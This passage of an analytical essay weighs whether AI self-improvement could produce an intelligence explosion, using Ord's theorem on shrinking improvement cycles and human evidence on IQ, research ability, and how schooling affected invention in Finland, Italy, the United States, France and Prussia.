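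If every round of improvement takes the same time, capability cannot have a vertical asymptote, however large each gain, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose capability starts at 2 and squares in every round. It goes to 4, 16 and 256, and after ten rounds it is a number with 309 digits. This growth is very fast, but capability is still finite after any number of rounds.

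To reach the asymptote, rounds have to become shorter, and quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. The doubling times in Yudkowsky's old illustration do this: two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. If rounds take 1 year, then a half, a third and a quarter, the total has no limit, and there is no asymptote. Writing $T_n$ for the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ for the capability added in it, Ord proves that growth has an asymptote exactly when

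$$\sum_{n} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite.}$$

The two conditions are independent. Adding the same small amount each round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough, and no increase in the gains can make up for rounds that don't.

Human generations never got shorter, and longer schooling if anything lengthened them. The human loop therefore could not have reached an asymptote, whatever its gain, so the absence of one is not evidence about returns to ability. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI developers can make their own rounds of improvement arbitrarily short, so the same theorem also makes the most extreme forecasts about AI less likely.

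He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the rounds reach their minimum length, and then level off. This could still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### What holds AI back as well

Sceptics can grant that AI research has shorter loops and still expect it to slow down. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks applies here, because research involves more than thinking, and faster thinkers save only the time spent thinking. The length of the loop also depends on what developers are improving. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades, while improving the main training of a large model takes months. An AI system can redesign its own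 scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of the system, and Ord expects improvements to it to run out quickly while the model inside stays the same.

Equipment is the main limit on progress in some sciences. Yudkowsky gives the examples of high-energy physics and astronomy, where researchers schedule every minute on a particle accelerator or a space telescope. He thinks most fields are different, because most laboratories close overnight, which they would be unlikely to do if a shortage of instruments limited their work. But many laboratories close because their experiments run without supervision or because nobody wants to pay a night shift. AI research probably depends on equipment, as astronomy does, more than it did when he wrote. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs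 grew about fourfold a year over the past decade.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster while leaving experiments and computers as they are, and guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold. By Thorstad's arithmetic, that requires everything other than thinking to take only about 2% of research time. Yudkowsky also guesses that making the computers 1,000 times faster would speed up research at most fivefold, which allows computing to take as much as 80% of the time. If computing takes anywhere near 80%, the two guesses can't both hold for a project with a fixed routine. But he expects the fast thinkers to change their routine and choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. So a large part of the disagreement is about how far careful thought can replace experiments, which nobody has tested at such speeds.

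Adding computing power may also bring diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in computing power would bring exponential growth in capability if the two grow in proportion, but only steady progress if each further step in capability needs several times as much computing power as the one before. They think the truth could lie anywhere between these possibilities, and that AI under current methods might reach its natural limits by the end of this decade.

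Better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips for a while, since they do more with the same hardware. But they may get harder to discover, as improvements to chips and crops did. Ord adds other limits: the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and a lack of training data on skills that nobody has written down. An explosion could stop at any of these, well short of what is physically possible.

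Yudkowsky replies to such arguments that a limit is reassuring only if it is low. A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but no protective suit would help anyone near it. He also expects a capable agent to look for ways around whatever is holding it up, as people did when they kept the economy growing for centuries despite one shortage after another. Both points are fair, but neither shows where the limits are, and researchers would need to measure AI research itself to find out.

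### How strong the AI loop is now

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI. Ord lists systems that found better methods of training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices (the calculation that takes up most of an AI model's computing), helped write the code for new models and ran experiments to improve existing ones. He calls these minor examples of partial automation. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun", and that the point at which obstacles will slow it is unknown.

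They also give figures for how fast AI is progressing. Each year, chips offer about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply the effective supply of computing roughly tenfold a year, far faster than any recorded human improvement, where a gain of three IQ points a decade counted as rapid.

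But fast progress doesn't show that the loop is strong. Spending grows because investors provide money, and chips improve because a large industry works on them. The figure for algorithms comes closest to measuring the loop, but human researchers did nearly all of that work over the past decade, so algorithms would have improved about threefold a year even if AI had contributed nothing.

To measure the feedback, researchers would have to find out how much AI speeds up improvements to algorithms, and whether that speedup grows with each new model. Suppose people alone improve algorithms threefold a year, and people with AI assistants improve them 3.6-fold. That is about 17% faster on a logarithmic scale, which is very useful to a developer. But if the next generation of assistants also makes progress 17% faster than people alone, progress continues at the same higher rate. There is a feedback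 loop only if better algorithms lead to a larger speedup.

Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress of about threefold a year from older work on image recognition and about sixfold from recent models. The recent estimate is higher, but the two studies covered different tasks and methods, so the difference doesn't establish that progress sped up, still less that AI caused it to.

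They also mention more striking achievements, such as hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. AI systems plainly can now do skilled technical work on a large scale, but in both cases a computer can check much of the result. These successes are weaker evidence about work that only an experienced researcher can judge, and they are not direct evidence of how much each model speeds up the development of the next.

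Ord shows that even good measurements of returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because whether growth has an asymptote depends on how returns behave at every higher level of capability. Near the border between growth that levels off and growth that runs away, small differences in returns decide the outcome, and existing measures of capability are rough. Generation times can be measured directly, and he suggests that governments might require leading developers to report them, especially for the main training of a model and for the later stage in which it practises on tasks that a computer can mark.

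### Where the four views part

The human record can't settle what machines will do, but it can help to decide between the four views where they disagree about people. They disagree first about how much a more able researcher adds. Chollet thinks that better brains would change little, the growth economists think that better researchers raise output in proportion but face harder problems, and Yudkowsky expects researchers' quality to matter far more than their number. Another disagreement is whether the century's longer schooling brought more invention, or mostly helped people to use existing ideas and catch up with what others already knew. The last is whether more able parents, teachers and researchers made the next generation more able, or the gains came almost entirely from outside causes such as better food and compulsory schooling.

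## Whether more able researchers produce much more

Chollet thinks that exceptional intelligence does not give people proportionate power over the world. In a 2017 essay, part of which the news site Mind Matters (2018) reprinted, he claims that a person with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact on their field than a person with an IQ of 130. He notes that the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. He asks how many of the roughly 50,000 living people with IQs of 170 or more will solve a problem even a tenth as important as the one Watson solved.

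In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky first quotes a retort by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" He then argues that the whole human range is "one tiny little dot" among possible minds. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but nobody concludes from this that humans can't reach the Moon. He can easily imagine a world where John von Neumann achieved no more than he did in ours, but a mind 100 times the size of his could do enormous things.

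Yudkowsky may be right about machines, but his argument doesn't show whether Chollet is right about people, and the growth economists' model depends on that. Chollet's examples can't settle the question, because moderately high IQs are so much more common than extreme ones. If IQs worldwide follow the normal curve, about 650 million people score between 120 and 140, or 13,000 for each of Chollet's 50,000 people above 170. Even if someone above 170 were 1,000 times as likely to make a discovery like Watson's, 13 of every 14 people who made one would come from the lower group. To find out whether extra ability matters, researchers have to compare success rates among people whose scores they recorded beforehand.

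### The top 1% in four parts

Chollet's claim is a strong form of what psychologists call the threshold hypothesis. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, describes the popular version, in which extra IQ stops helping at about 120. The main evidence against it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed very able children for decades. Its talent searches gave the SAT, the college entrance exam, to children under 13. The SAT was hard enough to separate the able from the exceptionally able, two groups that both get nearly everything right on ordinary tests for their age.

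*Three Crucial Dimensions for Students With Intellectual Gifts* (Lubinski and Kell, 2018) divides 2,329 participants in the top 1% of ability into four equal groups by their combined maths and verbal score at age 13. The bottom quarter averaged 858 and the top quarter 1231. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom to have earned a doctorate, published in science or literature, obtained a patent or reached the top 5% of incomes. Their odds of each were between 2.31 and 4.97 times as high. For example, if 5% of the bottom quarter held a patent, an odds ratio of 3 would mean that 14% of the top quarter did.

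The gap between the quarters is probably about 16 IQ points. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) gives the SAT scores that marked the top 1 in 200 and the top 1 in 10,000 children of that age. Those scores are 400 points apart on the two halves of the exam combined, and the same two ranks are 17 IQ points apart on a normal curve. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that one standard deviation of ability at the very top multiplies the odds of such successes by between two and five. This large effect is clear evidence against a threshold at 120 or 130.

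Patent rates were higher among people of higher ability, even within the top 1%. Lubinski and Benbow put the share of the general population with a patent at 1%. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) followed 2,409 participants from the top 1% in ability, about 7% of whom held a patent. The share was 15% among participants in the top 1 in 10,000 and 9% in a similar group from Duke University's talent search.

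| Group | Typical IQ on a normal curve | Share with at least one patent |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 100 | 1% |
| Top 1% | 140 | 7% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 159 | 9% to 15% |

Up to the top 1%, each additional 15 IQ points roughly doubles the share of people with a patent. Above that level, another 15 points raises the share by a fifth to three quarters, so extra ability still helps, but its benefit doesn't grow explosively. The table may understate the benefit at the top, because it counts a person with 40 patents the same as a person with one. The participants Park followed had 817 patents, or more than four for each patent holder, and one had won the Fields Medal in mathematics.

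Ability also matters among people with the same qualifications. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, grouped 1,586 participants by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within each group, the share with a patent or a scientific paper rose with maths scores at age 13. A peer reviewer suggested that teachers might have seen the scores and given the best pupils extra help, which then got them into better graduate schools. So the researchers compared 240 people who had attended one of the 15 best graduate schools with 766 who had gone elsewhere. In both groups, people with higher maths scores still tended to have more papers and patents.

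The kind of ability matters too. In Park's data, people who later patented something averaged 626 in maths and 471 in verbal reasoning at 13, while those who published novels or other books averaged 561 and 567. Lubinski and Benbow report that, in a group of 563, maths and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the differences in who published in which field or took out a patent, and that adding a test of spatial ability raised this to 18%. A rise in average IQ could therefore increase invention a lot or very little, depending on which abilities rose. The century's gains were large in spatial tests and small in arithmetic, and inventors tend to be strong in both.

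### Finnish conscripts who became inventors

The American study provides little evidence about people outside the top 1%. In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen studied a much broader group by linking Finnish census and patent records to the IQ tests the Finnish Defence Forces gave conscripts. They found that IQ raises a man's chance of becoming an inventor both directly and by leading to more education, and that it matters more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer.

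Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes a study's main result, that IQ accounts for 66% of the variation the model explains in who becomes an inventor, and parents' education for 16%. For doctors and lawyers, parents' education is the most important factor, at 40% and 53% respectively. These are shares of the variation the model explains, not of all the variation between people, so they don't mean that IQ determines two thirds of a man's chance of becoming an inventor.

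An earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), shows how much such percentages depend on the choice of factors. It attributed 81.7% of the explained variation to a man's own education and only 16.8% to his IQ. Clever boys stay in school longer, so a model that includes both education and IQ counts part of IQ's effect through schooling as an effect of education. A model that leaves out the man's own education counts all of that effect under IQ. Some of education's effect can also be counted under IQ, because schooling raises test scores and conscripts had already had different amounts of it when they took the army's test. Neither percentage measures how much more a nation would invent if everyone's IQ rose.

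The comparison of brothers is more persuasive. Brothers close in age grow up with the same parents and much the same income, and Aghion and colleagues still find a link between IQ and invention when they compare only brothers. The link therefore can't be due entirely to clever boys coming from better-off homes. But *The social origins and IQ of inventors* (2017), a column by the same economists, shows that the chance of becoming an inventor rises with the father's income in both Finland and the United States. In Finland, IQ also makes more difference to the sons of richer fathers. Aghion and colleagues take this as a sign that some able boys from poorer homes never get to use their talent.

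### What selection and opportunity do to the comparisons

Opportunity probably makes the effect of ability in the American study look larger than it is. Nature (2016) reports that many of the innovators such programmes identified had also been supported by enrichment courses when they were young. A reader of Stewart-Williams's post cites the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the participants in one top group had taken some form of accelerated schooling. When a study finds able children and then helps them, its results reflect both their ability and the help. But because nearly everyone in that group had accelerated schooling, it can't explain much of the difference between the group's members. Controlling for graduate school accounts for some differences in opportunity, but not for those in earlier years.

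Selection works in the opposite direction and can hide the effect of ability. If a university hires anyone whose combined ability and determination pass some mark, people of modest ability get in only if they are unusually determined, while the most able get in even if they are lazy. Among the people hired, the more able then tend to be less determined, so ability predicts success poorly even if it matters a great deal. This is one reason why a list of great scientists with ordinary IQs proves little. Feynman and Watson are on such lists because they succeeded, so they must have had plenty of whatever else discovery needs.

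A comparison of prodigies with graduate students fits this account. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, followed 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before the age of 13, and 586 students from the best American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s the two groups had been about equally successful. The talent search had chosen children by a test alone, while the graduate programmes had chosen people in their 20s for interest and commitment as well as ability. So a test before 13 can identify people as promising as those the best programmes admit a decade later, but the graduate students, who had already begun scientific careers and probably had less exceptional test scores, did about as well.

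Selection continues after people start work. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, finds that authors who produce better work stay in research longer. The quality of a typical scientist's work falls steadily over a career, but the fall is easy to miss because weaker scientists leave, which raises the average of those who remain. Anyone comparing young researchers with old ones is therefore comparing differently selected groups.

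Together, the studies give good reason to think that ability raises the chance of doing original work at every level studied, but they are less informative about how much. Selection and opportunity bias the estimates in opposite directions, and both the American and the Finnish figures mostly count people who invented or published something, without measuring the value of their work.

### Whether the gains reached the top

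If ability affects research output even within the top 1%, the effect of the century's rising scores on research depends on how much the top scores rose. Flynn's estimate of 300,000 potential Dutch geniuses assumed that scores had risen equally at every level. Gains confined to low scorers would produce more competent clerks and fewer school failures, but hardly any more physicists.

The share of people with very high scores depends on both the mean and the spread. Suppose the mean rises by 9 points, from 100 to 109. If the standard deviation stays at 15, a score of 140 falls from 2.67 to 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, and the share of people who reach it rises about fivefold, from 0.38% to 1.94%. If low scorers gained most, the spread would shrink. With a standard deviation of 12, a score of 140 is 2.58 standard deviations above the new mean, and the share rises only to 0.49%,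 about 1.3 times the original.

| Score on the old norms | Share before | Multiplied by, if the spread stays at 15 | Multiplied by, if it narrows to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.3% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 140 | 0.38% | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 0.04% | 7.3 | 0.7 |

The narrower curve has fewer people above 145 than there were before the rise, so a country could gain 9 points on average and end up with fewer exceptional scorers. Real distributions may not keep the normal shape when they narrow, but any estimate of how many more brilliant people the Flynn effect created needs evidence about the spread as well as the average.

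The evidence conflicts on whether scores rose among the most able children. In 2005 the psychologist Roberto Colom and his colleagues compared Spanish children tested about 30 years apart and found that the gains were concentrated in the lower half of the distribution. They took this as support for nutrition as the cause, since better food would have helped the worst-fed children most. In 2011 Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz examined three decades of scores from very able American children who had taken college entrance exams early, and found that they had gained too, mainly in mathematics.

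Both results could be correct, because they come from different countries and different tests. But the American gains may not have made the children any better at mathematics as adults. In Flynn's figures only younger pupils gained in mathematics, and Wai and Putallaz's subjects were about 12, so the gains among their top scorers might not have lasted. Talent search results also depend on who enters, and pupils may have prepared harder as the searches became better known. It is plausible that top scores rose, but there is little evidence that the pool of potential researchers became several times larger.

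### More researchers, less able on average

Researchers might not have become more able even if the whole population did. The United States tripled the share of its workforce in research after 1960, which required hiring people whom laboratories would once have turned away. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that this expansion cut the average ability of American researchers by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

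They couldn't measure research ability directly, so they inferred it from pay. In their model, people differ in how good they would be at research and at other graduate jobs, and choose whether to go to college and which job to take. Two facts about earnings suggest that newcomers lowered the average ability of researchers. The spread of researchers' pay has widened a lot since 1960, as it would if less able people had joined at the bottom. Also, researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, while people who move into research earn more than the graduates they leave behind. If the people who move are those on the borderline between research and other work, borderline researchers are less able than the average researcher.

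Nearly all of the estimated fall comes from the expansion of college. Researchers became a smaller share of graduates, which raised their average ability slightly. The 49% estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that pay became more unequal because graduates' abilities did. If employers instead began to pay their best people much more, the model would count that as a fall in the ability of everyone else. The model also leaves out any improvement in people's abilities over time. If longer training had made every researcher 40% more productive, the average would still have fallen by 29%.

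More direct evidence also indicates a decline in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu cite a study showing that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark dropped substantially after the government expanded PhD places in 2002. In the appendix to a later version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare Americans from two long-running surveys, which began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more spread-out scores on the army's entrance test than those in the earlier survey. Other workers showed no such change.

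Patents show a similar pattern. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations for patents granted in a given year than inventors who had started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the newer inventors may have had less experience, or more to learn before they could contribute. The test scores are better evidence because they don't depend on how hard it has become to invent things.

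The size of the fall is harder to believe than its direction. If research recruited only the most able people, and its share of the population rose from 1% to 3%, the average researcher's IQ would drop from 140 to 134. That drop would halve research ability only if 15 IQ points multiplied it by more than five, which is above the highest odds ratio among the precocious Americans. Either research ability depends largely on something other than IQ, or it rises far more steeply with IQ than those data suggest, or the estimate of 49% is too high.

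The finding implies that although the total amount of ability in research rose, the ability of the average researcher may well have fallen. Sceptics who argue that growth failed to accelerate even though researchers became more able may therefore be wrong about researchers' ability. The finding also means that research productivity fell partly because of who was doing the research, so ideas became harder to find more slowly than they seemed to. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that correcting for this raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85. Multiplying Jones's returns ratio of 1/3 by this factor gives about 0.6, which is much higher but still below 1.

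### Research taste in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress want to predict what will happen when AI systems become better than any human at research, so they need to know how much more very able researchers produce than others. They call the relevant ability *research taste*, the judgement to choose experiments that will teach a laboratory the most for the computing they use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Forethought, a research organisation, both estimate the value of better taste from the spread of ability among human researchers.

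The calculation can be done with a few lines of arithmetic. Start by asking how much more the best researcher in a thousand gets from the same computing than the median researcher does. The best in a thousand stands about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. If that person gets 4 times as much, and each standard deviation multiplies output by the same factor, the factor is

$$4^{1/3.1} \approx 1.57.$$

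An AI system twice as far above the median as the best human would then get 16 times as much from its experiments as the median researcher, and a system 10 standard deviations above the median would get almost 90 times as much. The fourfold gap is only an example, and these multiples depend heavily on it.

| Best human's advantage over the median | Value of one standard deviation | Advantage at twice the best human's distance | Advantage at 10 standard deviations |
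|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 1.57 | 16 times | 90 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 100 times | 1,700 times |

Nobody has measured the starting figure well. A researcher's record reflects luck, colleagues and access to computers as well as taste. Suppose the best researcher's record is 4 times as good as the median, and these other factors account for half of the variance in the logarithm of output. Then one standard deviation of taste multiplies output by only 1.37, and the advantage at 10 standard deviations falls from 90 times to 24 times. The studies of inventors don't give a better figure, because they mostly record whether people succeeded at all.

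The more serious objection is that the calculation extrapolates beyond human data. No human is 10 standard deviations above the mean, and a standard deviation only has meaning within the group that defines it. Yudkowsky's argument about the "tiny little dot" applies here as much as to Chollet, and on his view the forecasts could easily be too low.

These estimates could also be too high. Taste can only choose among the experiments that a laboratory can run, so its benefit is limited by how useful the best of them is. If the median researcher's experiments are a tenth as useful as the best possible ones, perfect taste would make them 10 times as useful, and more intelligence could not improve on that. The patent figures for the top 1 in 10,000 may show such flattening, since 15 extra points made less difference there than lower down. A forecaster who applies a constant multiplier beyond the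 best human assumes that the gains do not shrink, and there are no human data in that range to test the assumption.

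## Whether more schooling brought more invention

Research and patenting grew during the twentieth century as schooling lengthened. But almost everything else grew as well, so the long trends can't show whether schooling caused any of the invention. In Finland, for example, the number of students who began engineering degrees each year from 1951 to 1977 has a correlation of 0.98 with the number of American patents that Finns received each year from 1981 to 2007. Toivanen and Väänänen (2011) plot the two series together in *Education and Invention* and add that the match implies nothing about cause. Two quantities that both grow quickly will usually correlate, even if neither affects the other.

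Economists look for events, such as a new university or a change in admission rules, that gave some people more schooling than others for reasons unrelated to talent. They then compare how much the two groups invented.

### Training more engineers

In 1945 only two Finnish universities taught engineering, both in the south. Three more followed, in Oulu in 1959, Tampere in 1965 and Lappeenranta in 1969, and the yearly intake of engineering students tripled from 600 to 1,800 in less than 20 years. Toivanen and Väänänen matched the Finns who received American patents between 1988 and 1996 to national records of education and employment. A third of the inventors had a university engineering degree, compared with 2% of a random sample of working-age Finns. That gap doesn't show that the degree made anyone inventive, because people who like inventing may choose to study engineering.

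To get round this, they used the distance from a person's birthplace to the nearest technical university in the year the person turned 18. Finland's largest technical university was in Helsinki, more than 600 km from Oulu. Someone from Oulu who turned 18 in 1955 had to move far away to study engineering, but someone who turned 18 in 1965 could study at home. If distance affects invention only by changing who studies engineering, any difference in invention between people born near a technical university and people born far from one must come from the degrees.

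Living 100 km closer to a technical university raised the chance of getting a university engineering degree by about a tenth. From this, Toivanen and Väänänen estimate that a degree added 0.2 to 0.3 patents per person over the nine years. They also estimate that if everyone's nearest technical university had been the one in Helsinki, Finns would have received about 20% fewer American patents, or 13% fewer in their most cautious version. The published paper, *Education and invention* (2016), also gives the 20% figure.

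The effect on each engineer is uncertain. The estimate of 0.3, which allows for fathers' education, has a margin of error from almost zero to 0.6. The two economists acknowledge that towns with a technical university may also have the kind of industry that produces patents. People born there might then invent more even without a degree.

They also made a simpler comparison between people who turned 18 in the nine years before a university opened and those who did so in the nine years after. The table gives the results, and its last column subtracts the changes in the Helsinki region over the same years.

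| New university | Local people who became engineers | Local inventors | Extra inventors per extra engineer | The same, less the Helsinki trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oulu, 1959 | 0.7% → 2.2% | 10 → 59 | 0.09 | no extra engineers |
| Tampere, 1965 | 3.1% → 4.0% | 53 → 96 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Lappeenranta, 1969 | 3.4% → 4.1% | 14 → 22 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The Oulu result looks the most impressive but is the hardest to interpret. The share of engineers rose by 1.5 percentage points there and by 2.3 in the Helsinki region, so Oulu's increase was large only relative to its low starting share. The earlier Oulu group was also 48 to 64 years old when the patents appeared, an age at which fewer people invent. The Tampere and Lappeenranta figures are more convincing, though the Lappeenranta result depends on eight people. These two results and the estimates based on distance make it likely that the new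 universities raised Finnish patenting, probably by less than the 20% that readers tend to remember.

More technical education had a less straightforward effect in Italy. Until 1960, only graduates of academic high schools could take a university degree in science or engineering. In 1961, a reform opened these degrees to graduates of industrial high schools, which taught applied science to future technicians, with a limit on places that ended in 1965. In *Scientific Education and Innovation*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2017) followed 46,473 people who finished academic or technical high schools in Milan between 1958 and 1973, and compared how the invention rates of industrial and academic students changed after the reform.

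Among those who left school between 1965 and 1968, the share of industrial students who earned such a degree rose by 17 percentage points relative to academic students. Their overall rate of invention did not change detectably, because a fall among the best students nearly cancelled a rise among the rest. Before the reform, 7.4% of the quarter with the best final school exam results had obtained a patent. That share fell by 3.2 points, while the share among the other three quarters rose by 1.2 points. Among those who left school between 1969 and 1973, the share fell by 4 points for the best students, showed no clear gain for the others, and fell by 1.1 points for the whole group.

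The jobs these students took explain much of the difference. Before the reform, the best industrial students often worked in factories, close to the machines. One of them patented a device for testing industrial power screwdrivers, according to Kellogg Insight's *STEM Degrees Are Good for Careers* (2017), an article from the business school where Bianchi worked. With a degree, top students could become self-employed engineers or civil servants, and people in those jobs rarely patent. Weaker students with degrees mostly stayed in manufacturing but rose to better positions and patented more.

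Patents exaggerate both changes. A self-employed engineer may solve new problems for clients without patenting anything. Bianchi and Giorcelli also found no significant fall among the best degree holders in American patents, which cost Italians more to obtain and tend to protect better inventions. Patent applications name managers as inventors more often than other staff, so some of the weaker students' gain may reflect promotion. The weaker students' American patents rose too, which is better evidence of a real gain. But Bianchi and Giorcelli compared industrial students who earned degrees after the reform with earlier students who had similar school grades. Finishing a degree also takes determination, which grades don't fully capture, and determined people might have invented more even without a degree.

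Together, the Finnish and Italian results suggest that technical degrees raise invention when they lead people into inventive jobs and lower it when they let people take other jobs instead.

### Counties that won a college

A college might also promote invention nearby by supplying skilled people or spreading ideas. Towns with colleges do produce many patents, but governments and founders may have put colleges in places that were going to prosper anyway. *How Do Institutions of Higher Education Affect Local Invention?* (Andrews, 2023) compared American counties chosen as the site of a college with counties that were nearly chosen. Some of the choices were close to random. North Dakota drew lots to decide where to put its two universities, and the committee choosing a site for Georgia Tech voted 23 times without a result before Atlanta beat Macon by one vote.

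Andrews found that a college raised its county's patents by 62% a year relative to runner-up counties, but only 12% of the patents in a college's county came from its own alumni or faculty. If a runner-up county had 100 patents a year and the college county had 162, the college's own people would account for about 19 of the 162. At least about 43 of the extra 62 must therefore have come from other people.

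Patents seem to have risen mainly because colleges attracted residents. The American Economic Association's *Colleges and local economic growth* (2023) summarises the study and reports that a college raised its county's population by about 65%. Population and patents therefore grew by about the same proportion, leaving patents per person almost unchanged. Some runners-up received a state capital, prison or asylum as a consolation prize, and their patents grew nearly as much as those of the college counties.

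An earlier draft, *The Role of Universities in Local Invention* (Andrews 2018), contains further evidence that teaching was not the main cause. The college counties pulled ahead in patenting after the first decade, when they still had few graduates, and the gap stayed roughly constant for about 30 years as graduates accumulated. Colleges that taught engineering or agriculture raised patenting by 39%, compared with 35% for colleges that taught subjects such as Latin and divinity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agriculture's share of patents even fell in counties with agricultural colleges.

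The gap began to widen again after about 50 years. For a college founded in the 1880s, that was around when federal spending on university research grew enormously, although Andrews found much the same overall result when he left out the years after 1940. *Local Effects of Land Grant Colleges on Agricultural Innovation and Output* (Andrews 2021) found that agricultural colleges had their largest effect on local innovation after new laws increased funding for agricultural research. In these counties, the colleges' research may have mattered more than the training they provided.

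Russell, Yu and Andrews (2024), in *Higher Education and Local Educational Attainment*, found that the share of residents with a college degree is now 56% higher in college counties than in the runner-up counties. College counties therefore seem to have had many more graduates per head but roughly the same number of patents per head, although the two figures cover different periods. This is a good reason to doubt that college education in general makes a community inventive.

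However, the design doesn't credit a college with patents by graduates who move away. If someone studied at Georgia Tech and then patented an engine in Detroit, the patent counts for Detroit. The study is strong evidence about what a college does for its local area, but it can't show how much invention American colleges produced nationwide.

### Knowledge elites and literate workers

The Industrial Revolution provides earlier evidence, and the British case counts against the view that industrialisation required mass education. In 1855, with the first phase of industrialisation almost over, only 11% of British children were enrolled in primary school. Almost all Scandinavians could read by 1800, yet their countries fell behind. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) give both examples in *Human Capital and Industrialization*. They suggest that historians have measured the education of average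 workers when a small group who understood science may have mattered more.

To find such people, they counted subscribers per head in almost 200 French cities to the *Encyclopédie*, a French collection of scientific and technical knowledge published in the mid-eighteenth century. Cities with many subscribers did not have higher literacy than others, so the two can be studied separately. Cities with more subscribers grew faster between 1750 and 1850, as France industrialised, but had grown little or no faster than the rest before 1750. Literate places were richer at any one time, but literacy did not predict which places would grow.

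Squicciarini and Voigtländer used a survey of more than 14,000 French firms from the 1840s, and classed industries as modern or old by how many British patents they had produced. Firms in modern industries were much more productive where there had been more subscribers to the Encyclopédie, but firms in old industries were not. This is probably because educated manufacturers kept up with new machines, mostly from Britain, and understood how to run them. If so, the elite helped France adopt technology as well as invent it.

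Subscribers were also rich, so wealth alone might explain the new factories. Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that the presence of noble families, a sign of local wealth, was associated with growth only in places that also had many subscribers. This makes wealth a less likely explanation but does not exclude it, because a merchant who bought the *Encyclopédie* may have been more willing to invest than a noble who did not. Squicciarini and Voigtländer do not claim that the books caused the growth, and they accept that deeper differences in culture or institutions could explain both.

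Evidence from Prussia is more favourable to basic schooling. In *Education and Catch-up in the Industrial Revolution* (2011), Sascha Becker, Erik Hornung and Ludger Woessmann compared Prussian counties and found that those with more elementary education later had more workers in metals and other industries, though not in textiles. Factories could have led to more schools, so they used differences in schooling from before industrialisation. The main doubt is that counties with good early schools may also have had better officials or more active merchants, and those advantages would have lasted too.

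The French study measures the growth of cities and the Prussian study measures the number of industrial workers, so they don't directly contradict each other. Prussia was also catching up with Britain, and copying a known process requires many workers who can follow instructions. Textile machines often replaced skilled workers, which may be why schooling made no difference to that industry. Neither study shows that elementary schools produced inventors.

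### Years in school and national growth

If schooling makes a whole society better at improving its technology, countries that expanded their schools should have grown faster. In *Where Has All the Education Gone?* (2001), the economist Lant Pritchett found that output per worker had not grown faster in countries whose workers had gained more years of schooling. He suggested that some schools had taught very little, that in some countries educated people had gone into jobs that paid well but produced little, and that in others the number of educated workers had grown faster than the demand for them.

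Alan Krueger and Mikael Lindahl argued in *Education for Growth* (2001) that much of the missing effect was a result of bad data. Suppose that average schooling differs between countries with a standard deviation of 3 years, and that each country's figure contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.35 years. Errors then make up only about 1% of the recorded variation in levels. Now suppose that true gains over a decade differ between countries with a standard deviation of only 0.5 years. A recorded gain contains two errors, one from the start of the decade and one from the end. The share of the variation that comes from errors is now

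$$\frac{2 \times 0.35^2}{0.5^2 + 2 \times 0.35^2} \approx 0.49.$$

An ordinary statistical comparison would then find only about half the true effect of extra schooling. After correcting for such errors, Krueger and Lindahl found that an extra year of schooling raised national income at least as much as studies of individual earnings would predict.

Their correction restores support for the claim that schooling makes workers more productive, but gives much less support to the claim that schooling speeds up progress. If schooling only makes workers more productive, it has a level effect, as in Jones's accounting, and growth slows once schooling stops rising. If schooling also raises the rate at which people invent or adopt new technology, a well-schooled country should keep growing faster even after its schooling levels off. Krueger and Lindahl found that the initial level of schooling had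 little effect on later growth in the average country once they dropped some restrictive assumptions, which points to a level effect.

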